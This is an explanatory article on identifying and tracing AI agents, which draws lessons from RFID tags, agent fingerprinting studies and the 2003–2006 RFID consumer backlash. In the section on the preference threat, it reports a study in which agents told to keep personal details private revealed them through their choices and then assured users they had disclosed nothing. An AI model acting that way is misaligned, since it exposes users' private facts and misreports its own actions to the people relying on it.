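# Identifying and Tracing AI Agents: Lessons from RFID and Other Identifier Disputes

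## What does it mean to identify an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, sending emails or running code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Identifying an agent means establishing which one took a given action, and usually also which company runs it and which person it acts for. When an agent causes harm, investigators need to know which system did it and under whose authority, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues observed in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025). The same information can expose the person behind the agent. Manufacturers and retailers faced this problem around 2003, when they planned to put radio tags (RFID) with unique serial numbers on ordinary goods. Privacy groups objected that the numbers could be used to track whoever carried them.

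### What there is to identify

Suppose that a user tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel, for no more than €700. The agent searches several airlines' sites, compares fares, starts a second agent to look for hotels, and pays. The airline's website is the service, the program that receives the agent's requests. At least six things stand behind the purchase request that reaches it, and each could have an identifier of its own:

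- the model, the trained network that generates the agent's text and decisions;
- the software product, here a travel assistant, which combines a model with instructions and with tools such as a browser;
- the instance, the one running copy of the assistant that holds this user's request and history;
- the deployer, the organisation that runs the assistant for its users;
- the user, who asked for the trip;
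- the hotel-searching agent, and any further agents that it starts in turn.

The deployer of an agent may not have built the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines much of this vocabulary, gives the example of Microsoft putting OpenAI's systems into its own products. A service that learns the model's name therefore learns little about the sender. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards documents, papers and industry reports, treats two deployments of one model as the same identity at the model level, even if they behave differently. A product is less stable than its model because its instructions, tools and credentials can all change. One configuration can also run as thousands of instances at once, so an airline that knows only the product can't tell which instance made a bad booking.

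Many organisations do not draw these distinctions. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to access a service. If ten agents in a company's travel department share one key, the airline can identify the company but cannot tell which agent is making a request.

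Agents that copy themselves or call on other agents are hard even to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and calls on other companies' models for help. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an agent name that nobody claims, and some of the agents no longer exist. The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to let the law penalise an agent directly where no person was well placed to prevent the harm.

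Thick identification is the more contestable aim because it is useful only if penalties change what agents do. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties will do so, because agents already adapt to costs and obstacles. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they cite, argued in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among people. Dealing with a booking that runs over budget doesn't require settling that disagreement, because the user wants a refund from a company or a person, and thin identification is enough to find that company or person.

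### Identifiers, permissions and pseudonyms

An identifier is a string that refers to one thing and that others can recognise when it appears again. An attribute is a property that many things may share. "Agent 58213" is an identifier; "is an AI agent", "belongs to a licensed travel company" and "may spend up to €700" are attributes. For some purposes the airline needs only attributes. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent identifier" for both, so it may point to a particular agent or merely show that some agent was involved. Who gets to see an identifier or attribute is a separate decision. For a payment, it could be the bank, the airline, or both.

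Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. An airline that has confirmed that a request comes from the travel assistant still does not know whether the user agreed to a €1,100 fare. Flanagan argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that a service can also establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who granted it. The airline that sells the ticket will still learn the passenger's name, because the ticket has to carry it, but the sites where the agent only compared fares do not need it.

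A signature is a value that a sender computes with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the deployer signs the booking request, the airline can check that the request came from the deployer and that nobody altered the signed part. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all the web requests it sends so that a site can tell the real agent from an impostor. A signature does not by itself show that the user approved the fare, or which instance sent the request if all of a deployer's agents share one key.

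A pseudonym is an identifier that does not itself reveal who its holder is. The assistant might give each site it visits the pseudonym "traveller 4410" instead of its user's name. But sites that compare records can still link them without a name, which means working out that they concern the same agent or person. The hotel's records show that traveller 4410 asked for a step-free room, a job site's records show that traveller 4410 looked at vacancies in Lisbon, and the airline has the name on the ticket. Together, the three records describe a named person. If the assistant had used a different number on each site, the numbers alone would not have connected the records.

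### Why identify an agent

Flanagan, who writes on digital identity, gives four reasons to identify agents: liability, better service, security and commerce. Each reason requires very different information.

Assigning liability requires the most information. If the agent overspends, buys something the user had ruled out, or discloses confidential information, deciding who bears the loss requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful identity record would hold: the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools available to it, the scope and duration of its authority, and enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later. Most of this information matters only after something has gone wrong, and the airline does not need it to sell a ticket.

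To block a program that reserves hundreds of seats and never pays, an airline only has to recognise that the requests come from one source and refuse the next one. A pseudonym that stays the same on the airline's own site would be enough, and the name of the person behind it would add little. If the agent is malfunctioning, someone also has to stop it, so the airline needs a way to reach the deployer and enough detail to identify the instance. The Singapore Consensus lists such intervention among the functions of agent identifiers, along with verifying the other party to a transaction and attributing actions afterwards.

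A site needs almost no identifying information to serve an agent better. The attribute "is an AI agent" is enough for it to send fares as plain data, without the page layout that a human reader needs.

The information a site needs for commercial control depends on its business. Flanagan notes that agents threaten how some sites earn money when they compare prices and pay without their users seeing advertisements or upgrade offers. A site that wants to charge agents or turn them away only needs to know that they are agents. It needs to identify the product or deployer to admit a partner's assistant and exclude a rival's, and the user to keep marketing to the customer. A single identifier that served all these purposes would include the liability record even when an agent was only comparing prices.

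Identifying an agent could expose private information about its user. People give agents tasks that they would not announce. Flanagan's examples include looking for a new contract without the current client's knowledge, managing a medical condition, and getting help with websites because of a disability. Ordinary web tracking can show that someone visited several airline sites, but an agent's instructions can show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that their employer must not hear about. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents might amount to information about their users. It may also be easier to collect, because the activity passes through the deployer. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for binding agents to verified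 identities in China, also treats the privacy of people who operate agents as a legitimate interest, though it calls the means of finding out who is responsible for an agent "conspicuously immature".

### How far agent identification has come

In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues described three kinds of proposal: digital identities for agents that others can verify and audit, identifiers for single instances, and systems in which users set an agent's permissions and logs record what it does. They judged it too early to tell whether these would be effective or practical at scale, and named cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems. Three months later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote only that some developers were "working toward" protocols for identifying and verifying agents.

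Companies have since moved faster than standards bodies. Besides OpenAI's signed requests, the Singapore Consensus lists identity services for agents from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Yet Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of its lead writers, describe governance mechanisms for agents as "only just beginning to emerge" and list infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents as a research priority. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no single standard covered the whole life of an agent's identity. Authentication was the most mature part, but existing standards did not cover chains of delegation, such as the one from the user through the travel assistant to the hotel-searching agent.

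The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has only begun to discuss such chains. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that a session of that name took place at its later meeting in San Francisco, where the difficulty of identifying agents was a recurring theme.

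### The comparison with RFID

Designers can therefore still choose how much an agent identifier reveals. The makers of RFID systems faced a similar choice two decades earlier. Juels described the three main parts of an RFID system in *RFID Security and Privacy* (2005). The tag is a small chip with an antenna. The reader sends out a radio signal, which also gives the cheapest tags the power to send back a number. The database holds whatever its owner has recorded under that number, which can be a long history even though the tag stores very little. Readers can scan hundreds of tags a second without a line of sight, and large companies wanted to use the tags to track goods through the supply chain. The tags were meant to succeed the barcode, which identifies only a type of product. In Juels's example, a barcode identifies a 100-gram bar of a certain brand of 70% chocolate, while an RFID tag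 identifies the individual bar with serial number 897348738. The main scheme for numbering individual items in this way was the Electronic Product Code (EPC).

Once identifiers distinguished single items and not just product types, a number meant for stock control could also track a person. A tagged object sends the same number to every reader in range, and Juels pointed out that this permits tracking even if the number is random and carries no information. A shop that links the number to a credit card payment also has the person's name. An agent identifier added for efficiency or accountability may likewise let others track the people behind the agent. The travel assistant's product name is like a barcode, but a permanent identifier for the user's own instance is like a serial number on a coat that the user wears into every shop.

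The comparison between RFID tags and AI agents has limits. Most RFID tags answer a reader without alerting the person who carries them, whereas a deployer can program an agent to send different information to different services. Agents also raise a problem of accountability that tagged goods such as chocolate bars do not. Removing an agent's identifier to protect its user may leave the victim of a fraudulent booking with nobody to pursue.

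## How can a serial number be used to track a person?

An RFID tag stores a number and nothing about the person carrying it. The number can be used to track that person when readers in several places record it and someone connects one of those records with a name.

### From a number to a name

The most common form of the EPC, according to rfid-me's *SGTIN-96*, an online guide, packs a product's barcode number and a serial number into 96 bits (binary digits). The standard from GS1, the organisation behind the barcode, puts a header first, which sets the length and format of everything after it. Nextwaves' *EPC encoding*, a guide from an RFID supplier, lists the fields and decodes an example, which in base 16 reads 3034257BF7194E4000001A85:

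| Field | Bits | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 8 | 30 (base 16) | Gives the format |
| Filter | 3 | 1 | Marks a single item for sale, not a case or a larger load |
| Partition | 3 | 5 | Sets where the company's number ends and the product's begins |
| Company and product | 44 | 0614141 and 812345 | Identify the maker and the type of product |
| Serial number | 38 | 6789 | Identifies the single item |

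Suppose a manufacturer sews this tag into a coat. Every coat of the same model and size shares the first 58 bits. The other 38 bits allow about 275 billion serial numbers for that product alone.

When a reader at the till signals the tag, the tag returns all 96 bits. The shop's computer may then need the coat's history, which could be in the database of a manufacturer it has never contacted. The designers of the EPC planned a public directory for this, the Object Name Service (ONS). Juels compares it to the Domain Name System, the directory that browsers use to find the server behind a web address. The ONS would direct the query to the database of whoever managed the tag. That database might hold the coat's factory, shipping dates and shop, none of which includes the buyer's name.

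When a shopper pays by card for a coat with an RFID tag, the shop can link the tag's serial number to the shopper's name. If a reader at the door of another branch later picks up the same number, the chain can search its sales records to find out who has walked in. Another company's reader would record only the number, but that company could get the name by buying the shop's records or by waiting until the coat's owner paid by card there too. Juels saw an early sign of companies pooling their records in Verisign's EPC Discovery Service, which combined different organisations' sightings of a tag.

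Replacing the EPC with a random number would prevent what Juels calls inventorying, in which someone uses a tag reader to find out what a person is carrying, such as a type of medicine. It would not prevent tracking, because an observer only has to see that two records contain the same number. Encrypting the tag's data does not help either if the tag still sends a fixed identifier. Accidental duplicates would be too rare to confuse the observer. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible 96-bit numbers, so the chance of any match among a trillion randomly numbered tags is about 6 in a million. To prevent tracking, a tag would have to change its number between readings.

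### Seven threats to the person carrying the tag

By 2005, security researchers had grouped the dangers that tagged goods pose to individuals into seven threats: action, association, location, preference, constellation, transaction and breadcrumb. Each has a counterpart for an AI agent that shows one lasting identifier to every service, as the travel assistant would if it identified itself as "traveller 4410" everywhere, though some counterparts resemble the original threat much more closely than others.

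Most of the threats build on *association*. A shop that sells a tagged pack of aspirin can record who bought that specific pack, without the customer's knowledge or consent, whereas a loyalty card only shows that the customer bought aspirin. An agent creates the same link when it buys a plane ticket, because the airline learns which passenger traveller 4410 works for. The agent's identifier reveals more than the tag because an instance keeps working for one user, while people lend coats and throw packets away. The airline needs the passenger's name anyway, so the added harm arises when sites where the agent only compared fares also get the name.

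The *breadcrumb* threat comes from discarded items. Someone throws away a tagged bottle, a stranger uses it in a crime, and the shop's database leads the police to the first buyer. An agent's breadcrumb could be an abandoned account, or an identifier that another program has copied. A fraudulent order in the name of traveller 4410 would lead investigators to the wrong user. The parallel is weaker if the deployer signs the agent's requests, since a copied number is useless without the secret key. The deployer can also announce that it has withdrawn an identifier, while a bottle's tag keeps responding to readers unless someone has disabled it with the kill command.

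An observer who hides readers at a clinic and a railway station can follow a tagged coat from one to the other. This *location* threat is the one that applies least to AI agents, because they visit websites rather than places. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT's agent always connected through the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a web hosting and security company, so its network address revealed nothing about where its user was. Agents running on the user's own computer did show the user's address, which usually reveals a rough location. A travel assistant can also reveal where its user will be next month, which a tagged coat cannot.

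The EPC includes the maker and the product, so a thief with a reader could pick out the person wearing an expensive watch. This is the *preference* threat. The string "traveller 4410" contains no such information, but an agent's choices can be just as revealing. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read a private fact on one website and then had to choose an option on another. One option matched the fact, and a general option did the job equally well without revealing anything. In one test, an agent learned that its user was a trade union officer and later had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or as an individual. The user had told it not to disclose personal details. Across six models, agents that had read a private fact revealed it by their choice in 61.1% of sessions, and in 90.3% of sessions in the union test. In about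 a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. Using a different identifier for each site would not prevent this leak, because the leak needs no identifier. A lasting identifier makes it worse because sites can link the revealed facts.

The *action* threat is that someone will misinterpret what the tags do. Some makers of "smart shelves" suggested treating the sudden disappearance of several expensive items as a sign of shoplifting and photographing the customer, who might have knocked them onto the floor. A booking site could similarly conclude that traveller 4410 is hoarding seats when the agent is only retrying after an error. Such conclusions are even less reliable with agents because the fault may lie in the software rather than in anything the user wanted, yet the user suffers if the site blocks the identifier.

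If a tagged watch that always moved with one person's belongings begins to move with another's, an observer can infer a sale or a gift. The same *transaction* threat arises with agents when the travel assistant starts a hotel-searching agent that presents the same identifier, because the hotel's site can then connect the two. Unlike a watch, an identifier can be in two places at once, so its appearance elsewhere might mean delegation, copying or theft. If the agents carry an explicit record of who delegated what to whom, the site does not have to infer their relationship.

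### How few details single a person out

In the *constellation* threat, the tagged things a person carries form a pattern that RFID readers can recognise without identifying the person. This works even if the tags have no serial numbers and give only the type of product, as barcodes do.

Suppose 1 person in 100 is carrying each of five product types. If carrying one doesn't change the chance of carrying another, the share of people with all five is (1/100)⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, in a world of about 8.3 billion people.

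The same calculation can be done in bits, the units of information theory. A detail shared by a fraction *p* of people gives −log₂ *p* bits of information about who someone is. That is one bit if half of all people share it, two bits if a quarter do, and about 6.64 bits if 1 in 100 do. Five independent 1-in-100 details give about 33.2 bits. Thirty-three bits have 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible combinations, enough to give everyone alive a different one. The serial field of a single EPC is longer than 33 bits.

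Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone in the world a different combination if someone assigns the combinations so that none repeats, but nobody assigns belongings that way. For a person with a 1-in-10-billion set of items, the expected number of other people in the world with the same set is 0.83, and the chance that there are none is about 44%. A sixth item of the same rarity would reduce the expected number to 0.0083. Most observers do not need to search the whole world. In a city of a million people, the expected number of others who share a set of four such items is 0.01.

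The result of this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the items are independent. Consider a pushchair, nappies, wipes, baby food and formula milk. If 1 person in 100 has the pushchair with them, and each further item is present in half the cases where all the earlier ones are, the share of people with all five is 1/100 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 1,600. This combination provides 10.6 bits instead of 33.2, and fits about 5 million people. Items that seldom go together have the opposite effect. For example, a pushchair and a motorcycle helmet narrow the search by more than their separate frequencies suggest. Constellations also change whenever people change their clothes, so an observer may have to rely on a partial match.

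An agent with a lasting identifier can be tracked by that identifier alone. Its constellation, which might combine its language settings, its software version and the sites it visits, matters mainly when the identifier is missing. These traits are not independent of one another, but real browsing is still distinctive. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Oliveira and colleagues in which as few as four web domains were enough to re-identify most users in real datasets.

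### Were there enough readers?

In 2005 it was reasonable to call this threat speculative, because hardly anyone had RFID readers. Juels agreed for the time being, since RFID infrastructure was "scarce and fragmentary" and readers cost several thousand dollars each. He expected shops to need some years before they tagged individual items. The long-range tags suited to supply chains worked at more than ten metres under ideal conditions, but metal, liquids and the human body interfered with the signal. Juels therefore suggested that wearing a sweater might be the best protection against someone scanning its tag.

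However, a determined observer could read tags from farther away than the official ranges suggested. Contactless smartcards have a nominal range of 10 centimetres, but Kfir and Wool, whom Juels cites, estimated that a battery-powered reader could scan one from as far as 50 centimetres away. Once one reader has powered a tag, a second can pick up the reply from even farther away. Where readers were already common, their records did expose people. In one divorce case, a court subpoenaed data from a motorway toll tag, which undercut the defendant's alibi. The objection was therefore sound for coats and chocolate in 2005, but not for cars on toll roads. It also gave little assurance about the future, because someone who bought a tagged coat had no say in how many readers others would install later.

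On the web, every site can act as a reader, because it has to receive a request in order to answer it. Web servers routinely log each request's time and the sender's network address, at any distance and at almost no cost. The remaining obstacle is combining the logs of different sites. Trackers, companies whose scripts run on many sites, already do this for human visitors, and agents encounter them too. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compares an agent called browser-use with an ordinary automated browser on the same 11,435 pages. The agent encountered 6.00 tracking organisations per page and the ordinary browser 4.01. Part of the gap may exist because some sites blocked the ordinary browser, but on pages that blocked neither program, the agent still encountered 1.47 times as many.

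Browser makers have spent years making it harder for trackers to link visits. Trackers long relied on third-party cookies, small strings that an outside company stores in a visitor's browser and reads on every site that carries its scripts. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, browsers first restricted these cookies and later blocked them or kept a separate set for each site. Safari has blocked them by default since 2020. When users cleared cookies by hand, trackers could restore them from copies elsewhere in the browser. If agents had to send one lasting identifier to every service, trackers would regain the kind of link these measures removed.

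Agents could also make people harder to track. *Private Again* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent can restore a shopper's anonymity by combining private browsing, virtual payment cards, parcel lockers and temporary email addresses, all of which are already widely used. A tag in a coat offers its wearer no similar protection. *Private Again* adds that the same anonymity makes discrimination impossible to prove. A rule requiring the agent to show every shop the same identifier would undo much of this anonymity, because the shops could link the purchases even if the cards and email addresses differed.

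### Recognising agents that show no identifier

Websites can still recognise an agent that has no identifier by fingerprinting it, which means using details such as screen size, fonts, encryption settings and the timing of clicks. Several research groups tried this on agents in 2025 and 2026.

Researchers found it easy to recognise which agent product was visiting a website under test conditions. Fayolle and colleagues built websites and collected visits from six agents, older automation tools and people. Their classifier named the right source 99.3% of the time using all the available evidence, and 59.6% of the time using network addresses alone. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and writing in a forum. The students moved the mouse across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Such behaviour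 separated the agents from people and from one another with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). Browser details alone gave about 0.8. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identified six agents with 100% accuracy from complete visits, and its F1 score passed 0.6 after only three requests.

Real websites would probably identify agents less accurately, because the classifiers only had to choose from a short list of agents already recorded on the same pages. When Wang and colleagues tested their behavioural classifier on a type of task absent from its training data, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding browser details brought it back above 0.93. Kang and colleagues note that their method would mistake two products built on identical systems for one, and that its accuracy may decline as agents change.

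Identifying the model inside the product is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same agent software while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keypresses and timing. F1 scores for identifying individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. A classifier trained on one agent program did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought the overall score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random delays between actions worsened the classifier's results only until the researchers retrained it on delayed traffic.

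Internet providers and employers cannot read an agent's encrypted traffic, but they can see its timing and volume, and often the names of the sites it visits. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such traffic to tell 50 agents apart with an F1 score of 0.866. They then inferred which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents the person used. The right group was among their top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models and for 69.1% of 49 real users, compared with about 25% for three random guesses. Jeong and colleagues studied research agents, which visit 70 to 140 domains for a single question. They inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of invented users from several sessions, assuming that the users had no VPN and that the domain names were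 visible.

Linking one user's visits across sites is a different task from recognising a product, and it depends on where the agent runs. Wang and colleagues found that agents on a user's own machine mostly took on that machine's browser fingerprint. The students' computers produced 57 different fingerprints, though the most common accounted for an eighth of the sessions. A site may therefore be able to recognise a local agent much as it recognises an ordinary browser. Fayolle and colleagues report that Claude's browser extension can also inherit cookies from the user's browser.

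Cloud agents look far more alike. ChatGPT's agent reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores in both studies, whoever was using it. Fayolle and colleagues found that it keeps cookies between sessions, so a site can recognise a returning user, but a second site cannot read the first site's cookie. None of these experiments tested whether two sites could recognise the same user's instance of a cloud agent. If each instance had a lasting identifier, the sites could do this by comparing the numbers.

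## What did the RFID backlash change?

Between 2003 and 2006, campaigners persuaded several companies to drop or redesign trials of RFID tags on individual items. The industry responded with voluntary rules on telling customers about the tags and letting customers remove them, while legislators passed few new laws. Shops later tagged far more goods than they had during the protests, and hardly anyone objected.

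The most active campaign group was CASPIAN (Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering). Its founder, Katherine Albrecht, was then a doctoral student at Harvard. The group had begun by opposing supermarket loyalty cards. Larger civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined it on some statements. Their opponents were retailers, makers of consumer goods, chip companies and the Auto-ID Center, the university research group that developed the EPC.

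### The Benetton boycott

On 11 March 2003 the electronics company Philips announced that it expected to ship 15 million RFID chips that year for Sisley, one of Benetton's clothing brands. Philips wrote in its press release (SecureIDNews, 2003) that Sisley clothes already had the RFID labels, that wearers would not notice them and that they would stay in each garment for its lifetime. CASPIAN called for a boycott. On 4 April Benetton replied that it was still analysing the technology and had not yet studied whether to introduce it on an industrial scale.

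Many people took this as a retreat. The communication scholar Jordan Frith still describes it as one, writing in *Radio-Frequency Identification* that the protests worked and the trial ended. But Mauro Benetton, the group's marketing director, told RFID Journal that "we never stopped the test" (*Benetton Explains RFID Privacy Flap*, 2003). He also listed errors in the Philips release. Sisley made 15 million garments a year but did not plan to tag them all in 2003, and Benetton had about 1,800 shops, not 5,000.

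*RFID Privacy* (Garfinkel, Juels and Pappu, 2005) faults Wired News for reporting that Benetton planned to weave chips into its clothes. That report appeared the day after the Philips release, which made much the same claim. Mauro Benetton said Philips had confused the retailer with Lab ID, an RFID company he was president of. This explains only part of the error, because Philips had also quoted the Benetton Group's own data-processing director on tracking garments "throughout their lifetime". The campaigners were wrong about how far the project had got, but they had good reason to believe what they said.

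Besides the boycott, Benetton faced pressure from financial analysts, who were asking what the tags would cost and save. *Behind the Benetton Brouhaha* (RFID Journal, 2003) cites sources in Italy who said the company feared investors would sell their shares. The clearest concession to privacy was an offer to remove the tags before customers left the shop.

### Shelves that photographed shoppers

In July 2003 Tesco admitted to testing a "smart shelf" for Gillette razor blades in Cambridge, England. When someone picked up a tagged packet, a camera photographed them. A second camera photographed them at the checkout, and security staff compared the two images. A Tesco spokesman said the trial was meant to provide stock information, but Taipei Times (2003) reported that the store's manager had described giving the police photographs of a thief.

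On 12 August, CASPIAN (2003) called for a worldwide boycott of Gillette, and the trial ended that month. Campaigners claimed victory, while Tesco insisted the trial had come to a natural end. Tesco continued a second trial on DVDs, without cameras, according to SecureIDNews' *Tesco Continues Item Level Trials* (2003).

In July 2003, Wal-Mart cancelled a similar Gillette shelf in Brockton, Massachusetts, before it had ever operated. Frith credits the protests. According to Anderson's *Wal-Mart Pulls Tags Off RFID Test*, the company's spokesman told reporters that the decision was a matter of business strategy and that the shop had never finished installing the shelf or stocked products with chips. In *The Shelved Shelf*, Roberti (2003), the editor of the industry's main trade journal, cited repeated delays, the price of tags and the box of wires and components that each four-foot section of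 shelf needed. He thought bad publicity might have contributed "to a small degree".

Wal-Mart ran a trial with Procter & Gamble in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma. For four months, Procter & Gamble researchers 750 miles away watched by webcam as shoppers took tagged lipsticks from a shelf. According to The Register's *Wal-Mart turns customers into RFID lab rats*, an employee told the *Chicago Sun-Times* about the trial, and Wal-Mart confirmed it after first denying it. Roberti defended the companies in RFID Journal's *The Real Scandal* (2003). The tags had a range of less than an inch, no database connected them to buyers, and Procter & Gamble said it had not saved the images. A sign also notified shoppers of closed-circuit television and "electronic merchandise security systems".

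Roberti's facts are good evidence against the charge that the companies were building profiles of shoppers, but weak evidence against the charge of secrecy. Few people would take "electronic merchandise security systems" to mean radio tags, or guess that researchers in another state were watching them. The tags' lasting serial numbers, which could be used to track someone outside the shop, mattered little in these trials. The harm came from the cameras, and any sensor that detected a missing packet could have triggered the Cambridge camera.

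### Metro, Tesco and Levi's

A hidden serial number did matter in Germany. The retailer Metro tested tags on cream cheese, shampoo and razor blades at its "Future Store" in Rheinberg. In early 2004, the digital rights group FoeBuD held one of the store's loyalty cards to a reader during a lecture by Albrecht, and an identification number appeared. The store's brochure had not mentioned a chip in the card, according to FoeBuD's *Newsflash 2004-02-05* (2004).

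Metro said that the RFID chip in its loyalty card contained only a customer number, which the shop used to check the age of people who wanted to watch DVD trailers. Computer Weekly's *Metro Store Rejects RFID Tags in Loyalty Cards* reported a spokesman's statement that Metro went back to barcodes because of the protests. Only 40 people came to FoeBuD's demonstration, yet Metro agreed to replace 10,000 cards, according to FoeBuD's *German revolt against RFID*. Metro gave up little, since a barcode could do the same job. In November 2004 it became the first retailer to move RFID from trials into commercial use, in its supply chain, eWeek's *Metro Group Beats Wal-Mart to RFID Punch* (2004) reported. The protesters had stopped Metro from attaching a radio number to known customers, but it still used RFID to track stock.

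CASPIAN's later boycotts had less visible effect. In January 2005 it called for a boycott of Tesco until the chain stopped tagging individual items, according to Indymedia UK's *CASPIAN Announces worldwide Tesco Boycott on BBC Television* (2005). Tesco replied that the tags were on packaging that customers could throw away. In April 2006 CASPIAN asked Levi Strauss to end an RFID pilot in several shops, as Apparel News' *Consumer Group Attacks Levi's RFID Program* reported. Levi's told eWeek that its tags hung from the jeans like price tags, that customers could remove them, and that signs in the shops explained them (*Levis New Style*).

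Levi's continued its RFID programme despite the backlash. According to a GS1 case study, the programme began with a pilot in 2005, expanded to ten more shops in 2006, and reached every shop in 2010. RFID Journal's *RFID Is In Fashion* reports that in Mexico City, where Levi's began tagging in 2005, staff removed the tags before customers left.

### The case for a moratorium and the case against

On 14 November 2003, CASPIAN, the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and five other groups issued a joint *Position Statement on the Use of RFID on Consumer Products*, which other consumer organisations and individual experts also endorsed. The groups asked companies to stop tagging individual consumer items until a neutral body had assessed the technology. They also wanted bans on making customers accept tags, on tracking people without written consent and on uses that reduced anonymity, such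 as tags in banknotes.

The groups accepted some uses of RFID. They allowed tags for tracking medicines to the pharmacy or goods to the shop, provided that the tags were removed or destroyed before customers handled the goods. They also accepted tags that warned landfill operators of toxic contents, because these tags need only a general message, not a serial number.

Much of the statement answers the claim that the technology was too weak to threaten anyone. The groups argued that tracking cars on a motorway would require readers only at the entrances and exits, not every few feet. They said a range of two inches might even suit someone tracking shoes with readers in the floor, because other tags would interfere less. They also predicted that tags would become cheaper and spread to more products.

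The industry made its case at a June 2004 workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. One speaker estimated that retailers lost $180 billion to $300 billion a year because they didn't know where their goods were, according to the FTC staff report *Radio Frequency IDentification* (2005). Others expected faster recalls, fewer counterfeit medicines and less theft. They doubted that anyone would build the shared tracking network that campaigners feared, since Wal-Mart would not want its competitors to read its tags. Reading a tag from far away also required an antenna about the size of a plate.

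Confidential documents damaged the industry's credibility after CASPIAN found them on the Auto-ID Center's public website in July 2003. They included a public relations firm's plan to "neutralize opposition". EDRi's *RFID developers aim to neutralise opposition* (2003) reports that the firm suggested recruiting possible critics to a privacy council, and that the documents included the idea of renaming the devices "green tags". The centre expected consumers to be apathetic and to resign themselves to the tags. In *Do the Right Thing*, Roberti (2003) accused CASPIAN of invading the centre's privacy but also urged companies to be open about their trials.

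Some of the campaigners' fears have not come true. The 2003 statement warned of a worldwide register that would link every object to its buyer, and no such register exists. In 2005, Juels already found plans to put tags in euro banknotes implausible, though the European Central Bank had reportedly considered them. Some evangelical Christians feared that RFID was the "Mark of the Beast" from the Book of Revelation. The campaigners were right that companies would photograph shoppers and hide chips in cards, and both had happened by early 2004. They were also right that tags would become cheap.

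### Rules, promises and laws

In October 2002, before the boycotts began, the computer security researcher Simson Garfinkel proposed an "RFID Bill of Rights", which had no legal force. As Garfinkel and colleagues summarise it, people would have the right to know whether a product contains a tag and to have the tag removed or disabled when they buy the product. They would also have the right to know what information the tag stores, to correct any errors, and to know when, where and why someone reads it. Finally, people who refuse tags should not lose access to services. A customer who disables a tag should still be able to return the goods, and a driver without a toll tag should still be able to use the road.

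The Auto-ID Center published its own privacy principles on 1 September 2003. According to RFID Journal's *Preparing a Privacy Strategy* (2003), they would give consumers the right to know about tags and readers, to have tags permanently deactivated for free, and to buy tagged goods without their personal details being linked to the tag's number.

The industry's later guidelines were weaker. EPCglobal, the body that took over the EPC, required its members to label tagged products, educate consumers and publish their policies on personal data. Customers could "discard or remove or in the future disable" tags, so permanent deactivation was postponed. The FTC staff's summary of the guidelines describes a duty to obey existing law and publish a policy instead of the earlier promise not to link purchases to people.

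The guidelines applied to all members of EPCglobal, which offered a forum for complaints, but they were not law. The FTC's staff learned about compliance largely from the companies themselves. Wal-Mart said that it had put up notices and had no readers on its shop floors. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, went further in its menswear trial. It put the tags on large, removable labels, did not scan them at the till and read them only when the shop was closed. It could therefore count stock without recording who had bought which suit.

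In March 2005 the FTC's staff recommended self-regulation with "meaningful accountability provisions", but no new law. Existing law still let the FTC enforce some promises. The agency's chairman, Deborah Majoras, told a senator that it could act against a company whose privacy policy misstated how the company used RFID, according to RFID Journal's *FTC Readies an RFID Report*. Companies that made no promises about RFID faced less risk of such action. The day after the staff report appeared, a group of Republican senators pledged to protect RFID from "premature regulation" (Quirk, 2005, *FTC doesn't want to get involved in rulemaking for now*).

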